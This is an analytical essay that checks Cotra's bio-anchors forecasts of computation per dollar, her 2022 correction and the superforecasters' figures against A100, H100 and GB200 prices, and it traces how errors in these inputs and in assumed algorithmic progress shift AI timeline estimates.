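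Comparing the A100 with the GB200 gives the closest test of Cotra's forecast, because it starts in the year she made it and ends with a chip that laboratories bought in large numbers in 2025. In constant dollars and 16-bit arithmetic, price-performance doubled every 2.8 years. That doubling time is too long for a fair test of her rate, because she expected a gain from 8-bit arithmetic. Counting every FP8 operation as a full operation shortens it to 1.8 years, which is too short because real training runs do not get the whole speed-up.

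Low-precision training typically achieves a speed-up of about 1.6 times, which gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. This assumes that all developers train in FP4, but few outside NVIDIA have published large FP4 runs. The best estimate is therefore between 2.0 and 2.8 years, a range that includes Cotra's 2.5 years. Including the server would move the estimate towards 2.0 years.

The superforecasters' 4.1-year doubling time should be compared with different data, because it concerned retail prices and left out gains from shorter number formats. The nearest match is the price-performance of the record holders in Our World in Data's FP32 series, which doubled every 2.2 years. But that series ends in 2023, while the superforecasters' rate applies from 2024 to 2050, so the comparison shows only that they expected a marked slowdown.

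Barnett's assumed doubling time of three to four years referred to computation in general, so the closest comparison is Epoch AI's result for general GPUs. Their price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, faster than he expected. Epoch AI's data end in 2021, so they can't show whether the slowdown he predicted came later.

### The results in order

The table ranks the main results in constant dollars and places the four assumed rates among them.

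| Doubling time | Measure or assumption |
|---|---|
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, average of chips sold, 2023–2025 |
| 1.8 years | A100 to GB200, FP8 allowed |
| 1.9 years | MIT study, 16-bit, 2007–2025 |
| 1.9 years | A100 to GB200, 16-bit, system list prices |
| 2.0 years | A100 to GB200, with a realistic low-precision speed-up |
| 2.0 years | Assumed: fast end of the usual range |
| 2.1 years | Epoch AI, machine learning chips, FP32, to 2023 |
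| 2.2 years | Our World in Data, best GPU on sale, FP32, 2008–2022 |
| 2.3 years | MIT study, 32-bit, 2007–2025 |
| 2.5 years | Assumed: Cotra |
| 2.6 years | A100 to GB300, Epoch AI's index |
| 2.8 years | A100 to GB200, 16-bit, chip prices |
| 3.0 years | Assumed: slow end of the usual range |
| 3.7 years | A100 to GB300, 16-bit, chip prices |
| 4.1 years | Assumed: tournament superforecasters |
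| 4.9 years | A100 to H100, 16-bit, chip prices |

Every trend fitted to many chips is faster than Cotra's assumed rate. The slower results all come from comparing single chips with the A100. The two slowest involve chips that were unusually poor value for 16-bit training: the H100 at its shortage price and the GB300 with its FP4 speed left out.

Over the 4.75 years from the A100's launch to early 2025, a doubling time of 2 years predicts a 5.2-fold gain in price-performance, 2.5 years a 3.7-fold gain, 3 years a 3.0-fold gain and 4.1 years a 2.2-fold gain. The GB200's measured gain was 3.2-fold in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5.1-fold with the low-precision speed-up. Uncertainty about its price alone gives a range of 2.8 to 3.6 for the 16-bit gain. These results are evidence against a doubling time as long as 4.1 years, but they aren't precise enough to show whether 2.5 or 3 years was the better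 assumption.

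## Forecast computation per dollar for 2024 and 2025 against real chips

Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years lies within the range measured from real chips. But in August 2022, within two years of making the forecast, she judged that her starting figure for 2020, 1e17 FLOP per dollar, had been nearly ten times too low.

### Cotra's correction of August 2022

Hadshar quotes the three reasons Cotra gave. The A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100, her reference chip, and came out almost as soon as she had published the report. Big companies paid only a half to a third of the $1 an hour she had assumed for a V100. Developers had also raised utilisation from about one-third to about one-half. With 2.5 for the chip, 2.5 for the discount and 1.5 for utilisation, the 2020 level becomes:

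1e17 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4e17 FLOP per dollar

Cotra kept the doubling time, which she understood had roughly held since 2020, though she had not looked into it deeply. At that rate, computation per dollar quadruples in five years, so her forecast for 2025 rose from 4e17 to about 3.8e18.

All three factors look high next to the prices and training runs of the time:

| Reason | Cotra's factor | Factor from list prices and training runs |
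|---|---|---|
| A100 instead of V100 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Discount for large buyers | 2.5 | 1 to 1.9 |
| Higher utilisation | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All together | 9.4 | 2.3 to 4.3 |

The A100 has 2.5 times the V100's peak speed. NVIDIA listed the DGX A100, with eight A100s, at $199,000 and the older DGX-1, with eight V100s, at $149,000, so the A100 system offers 1.9 times the peak speed per dollar.

The discount is the most doubtful of the three, because Cotra seems to have counted part of it twice. V100s rented for $2 to $3 an hour on average, so a rate of $1 already included a large discount. Dividing that rate by 2.5 gives 40 cents. Even the owner of a DGX-1 paid 53 cents per chip-hour over four years of uninterrupted use. To reach 40 cents, a buyer would have needed a quarter off the list price and free networking, buildings and electricity.

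For utilisation, Meta's runs on H100s reached about 40%, which is 1.2 times Cotra's original assumption.

Cotra had, however, rounded her 2020 level down to 1e17 from the 1.5e17 that a V100 delivers at $1 an hour. With the exact number, the highest combination in the table gives a little over 6e17. An A100 bought in a DGX at list price delivers the same amount per dollar if it runs for four years at 40% utilisation, before counting the costs of power, networking and buildings. The corrected level of 9.4e17 was therefore probably already at least 1.5 times too high in 2020.

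Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which extends Cotra's model, estimates the cost of running a computation the size of a human brain. Davidson assumed that an A100 rents for $1 an hour and performs about 1e14 useful operations per second, just under a third of its peak. That is 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar. Applying Cotra's discount and her higher utilisation raises it to 1.4e18, still below her corrected forecast of 2.2e18 for 2023.

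### The 2025 forecasts against the H100 and Blackwell

At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, an H100 delivers:

989e12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.1e17 FLOP per dollar

DeepSeek's V3 run gives a similar figure without any assumption about utilisation. The run took about 3.3e24 FLOP and 2.7 million GPU-hours, so at $2 an hour it achieved 6.2e17 FLOP per dollar.

Buying GPUs can be cheaper than renting them at $2 an hour, though, and Cotra's correction concerned large buyers. An H100 and its share of a cluster cost about $1.40 an hour over four years of continuous use, plus about 12 cents for electricity. A rough estimate for the GB200 is $60,600 per GPU, or $1.73 an hour over the same period, plus 20 cents for electricity. The $60,600 consists of $42,000 for the GPU's share of a rack, $10,000 for the wider network, and $8,600 for the building and power supply. The building and power figure is scaled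 up from about $5,000 per H100 to account for the GB200's higher power.

The table compares these cases at 40% utilisation, in units of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's model uses 2020 dollars, so the last two columns are comparable with her forecasts of 4 and 38 in these units.

| Case | Cost per hour | 16-bit, current dollars | 16-bit, 2020 dollars | FP8 at double speed, 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
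| H100, specialist provider, on demand in 2025 | $2.70 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 13 |
| H100, rented at $2 | $2.00 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 18 |
| H100, owned for four years | $1.52 | 9.4 | 12 | 23 |
| B200, rented in January 2026 | $5.00 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 16 |
| GB200, owned for four years | $1.93 | 19 | 23 | 46 |

The original forecast was more accurate than Cotra's later criticism suggests. It assumed cheap rental and one-third utilisation. Under those assumptions, an H100 delivered 5.5e17 to 7.4e17 FLOP per 2020 dollar in 2025, so the forecast of 4e17 was too low by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. At AWS's on-demand price, the forecast was too high, even after AWS cut that price in June 2025.

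For the large buyers Cotra had in mind in 2022, her original forecast was much too low and her corrected one too high. Compared with an owned H100, the original was 2.9 times too low and the correction 3.2 times too high. Compared with an owned GB200, the original was almost six times too low and the correction 1.6 times too high. Leading developers were moving from the H100 to the GB200 in 2025, so a fair figure for a large buyer is perhaps 1.6e18. Cotra's correction was therefore in the right direction but about 2.3 times too high. Multiplying her original forecast by four would have been about right, and four is also near the top of the range that list prices suggested for 2020.

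Ownership costs are a favourable test because they assume that a chip is never idle. If the GB200 were busy only 80% of the time, it would deliver 1.9e18 FLOP per 2020 dollar instead of 2.3e18, and the correction would be twice the real figure.

Counting FP8 as twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic puts the GB200 above Cotra's corrected forecast, but real training runs have not shown a gain that large. DeepSeek trained in FP8 at about 340 TFLOP/s per chip, slower than Meta's H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.6-fold speed-up that researchers typically measure for low-precision training would put an owned GB200 at 3.7e18 FLOP per dollar, almost exactly Cotra's corrected forecast. To reach that figure, a developer would have needed the newest chips, four years of constant use and a working FP4 method, and in 2025 NVIDIA was still simulating FP4 in its first long run. The corrected forecast is therefore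 close to the best achievable with 2025 hardware and well above what most developers achieved.

Large buyers also don't always receive a discount. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about $11 an hour for each GB200 or GB300 in 2026. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, that buys 3.3e17 FLOP per dollar, or about 4.1e17 per 2020 dollar. Cotra's original forecast for 2026 was 5.3e17 and her corrected one 5e18, so for this customer even the original was too high, and the correction was about 12 times too high. The contract price reflects a shortage more than the cost of hardware, but anyone forecasting the cost of a training run still has to decide whether to predict hardware costs or the prices customers pay during shortages.

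### The tournament's 2024 forecast and the Epoch AI comparison

The superforecasters' median of 7e17 for the end of 2024 came from a different question, which concerned retail chip prices and did not involve utilisation, servers or bulk discounts. Hadshar suggests that bulk discounts alone explain most of the gap between this figure and Cotra's 3.8e18, but the gap is a factor of 5.4, and a 2.5-fold discount reduces it only to 2.2. One more year of progress accounts for a further factor of about 1.3, so the two forecasts would still differ by a factor of about 1.6 on the same terms.

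Hadshar's post compared both forecasts with an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar for 2023 and judged both "already inaccurate". The estimate was far above the superforecasters' range of 3.6e17 to 1.5e18 and slightly above Cotra's corrected forecast for 2025. Because price-performance was unlikely to fall, Hadshar concluded that Cotra's higher forecast would necessarily be more accurate. Hadshar found the superforecasters' error especially striking because they had made their forecast later than Cotra, and for an earlier date.

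Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study gives the same value, 4.2e18, for AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming card. That value assumes peak FP32 speed and two years of continuous use. Unlike Cotra's figure, it doesn't account for the gap between peak and real speed or for any cost besides the card.

Both omissions are large. One-third utilisation reduces 4.2e18 to 1.4e18. AMD launched the card at $999 and rates it at 355 watts, so two years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour add about $620. Including electricity lowers the figure to about 8.6e17, which still leaves out the price of the rest of the computer. Our World in Data warns that its own price-performance series also leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

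Epoch AI warned that some chips with good price-performance lack the reliability or the fast links that a large cluster needs. An H100 can exchange data with nearby GPUs at 900 GB/s, seven times the speed of the ordinary PCIe connection that links most computer components. A laboratory that bought thousands of Radeons would have got cheap arithmetic, but the cards would have sat idle much of the time while data moved between them.

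The next table applies Epoch AI's method to the H100 and B200, using prices of $30,000 and $35,000 with no adjustment for inflation. Values are again in units of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, so the tournament forecast is 7.

| Chip and format | At peak speed | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 7900 XTX, FP32 | 42 | 17 |
| H100, FP32 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| H100, 16-bit | 21 | 8.3 |
| H100, FP8 | 42 | 17 |
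| B200, 16-bit | 41 | 16 |

By coincidence, the H100 also reaches 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar, but only at its peak FP8 speed. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation it delivers 8.3e17, before counting the cost of its server and electricity. Cotra's corrected forecast for 2023 was 2.2e18, more than twice that. The comparison with the Radeon made her corrected forecast look slightly low when it was already too high for the chips that laboratories were buying. Extending 4.2e18 at Epoch AI's growth rate for the best GPUs, 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, gives about 6e18 by 2025. That is more than an owned GB200 delivers, even with FP8 at double speed.

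The Radeon is a fairer test of the superforecasters than of Cotra, because their question asked for the lowest price on a widely used processor and didn't restrict them to chips suitable for training large models. If the conversion to FLOP per dollar used a two-year life at peak speed, their median corresponds to about 9 cents for a billion operations per second. The Radeon, which went on sale only weeks after the tournament closed, already offered that for 1.5 cents in 2022. On that assumption, their median price was too high by a factor of six.

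However, 7e17 was an accurate estimate of the cost of training. It is within 20% of the figure for an H100 bought as a bare chip and almost equal to the figure for one rented at $2 an hour. This was luck, since many of the forecasters had used outdated data that did not include the H100. Still, Hadshar used the number for training costs, as an input to Cotra's model, and for that purpose it was more accurate than Cotra's corrected forecast.

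### What an error in the level does to timelines

An error of this kind moves the date at which a training run becomes affordable by:

years = ln (size of the error) ÷ ln (yearly growth factor)

The result depends heavily on the choice of growth rate. Falling prices cause only part of the growth. Developers also spend more each year and find algorithms that need less computation.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to make up a tenfold error |
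|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 8.3 years |
| Cotra's forecast after 2025, including spending and algorithms | About 2.2 times | 2.9 years |
| Computation in the largest training runs, Epoch AI's data | 3.6 times | 1.8 years |
| The same, with better algorithms included | 10.7 times | 1 year |

The second row assumes that spending doubles every 2.5 years and that the computation needed for a given result halves every three years, which is in the middle of Cotra's range. Under these assumptions, her ninefold correction moved the affordable date forward by almost three years. The 2.3-fold overshoot accounts for about one year.

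In the same update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, but mostly for reasons other than the hardware correction. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance and put that correction last. Her main reason was that AI might transform the world once it could automate AI research, even before it could do nearly everything a remote worker can.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the effect was much larger. The probability that enough computation is available for transformative AI falls from about 46% to 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. Even the superforecasters' most optimistic inputs give only 32% by 2050. The lower starting level contributes little to this. By 2040, Cotra's corrected forecast of computation per dollar is about 23 times the superforecasters'. The gap is a factor of 4.5 in 2025, and her faster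 doubling time multiplies it by 5 over the next 15 years.

Even a perfect forecast of chip prices would have removed only a small part of the disagreement about timelines, because spending matters far more. Cotra expected a developer to be willing to spend about $100 billion on a single training run by 2040. The superforecasters put the largest run of 2024 at $35 million and expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, which implies about $130 million in 2040, more than 700 times less than Cotra's figure.

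All of these figures assume Cotra's estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires, which the tournament did not ask about. Hadshar notes that the model is very sensitive to this estimate. If the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very soon even if spending and price-performance grow as slowly as the superforecasters predicted.

### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

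Two later reviews compared forecasts like Cotra's with what had happened since. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data on AI progress. The blogger Scott Alexander then used Crox's numbers to assess Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Both reviews depend on Epoch AI's estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Alexander found that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's estimate is 200%, or a tripling. For hardware, Crox used a 35% annual improvement, from the low end of Epoch AI's estimates, while Cotra's doubling time implies 32%.

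Over five years, the difference in hardware growth compounds to a factor of 1.1, while the difference in algorithmic progress compounds to a factor of about 65 and exceeds Cotra's ninefold hardware correction in less than three years. Alexander estimates that total growth was 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. (By coincidence, 3.6 is also Epoch AI's figure for growth in computation without better algorithms.) He argues that changing only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current views.

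Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can improve fastest on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. According to Alexander, later research found instead that researchers have already made most of the available gains on easy tasks, while the most advanced models still have much room to improve. Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

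The algorithmic figure is also the least certain of Epoch AI's numbers. Researchers can check a chip's speed and price directly, but they have to infer progress in algorithms from models that differ in size, data and purpose, and estimates vary by a factor of ten depending on the task. Some critics think Epoch AI's method confuses making existing models cheaper with making new ones better. Crox tested a pessimistic case in which algorithms improve by only 50% a year. That is still faster than Cotra assumed, so her error on algorithms would remain the larger one, but after five years it would be a factor of 2 rather than 65. Her error in the 2020 hardware level could then be just as large.

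Epoch AI's numbers affect Davidson's model less than Alexander's summary suggests. Alexander writes that with these numbers the model predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people do) in 2030, but Crox had made two changes. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required for full automation by a factor of 5,000, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth and other uncertainties to arrive at about 2030.

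Both reviews compare yearly growth, so neither tests the level of computation per dollar. This omission matters little at recent growth rates. Epoch AI's figures imply that even if computation had not become any cheaper, developers would have gained a factor of 7.9 a year from higher spending, longer training runs and better algorithms.

Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Crox expected growth in computation to slow by around 2030, when the datacentres for the next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, the price of computation would matter more. A tenfold error in that price would take about four years to make up if algorithms improved by 30% a year, and a little over a year and a half if their efficiency still tripled each year.
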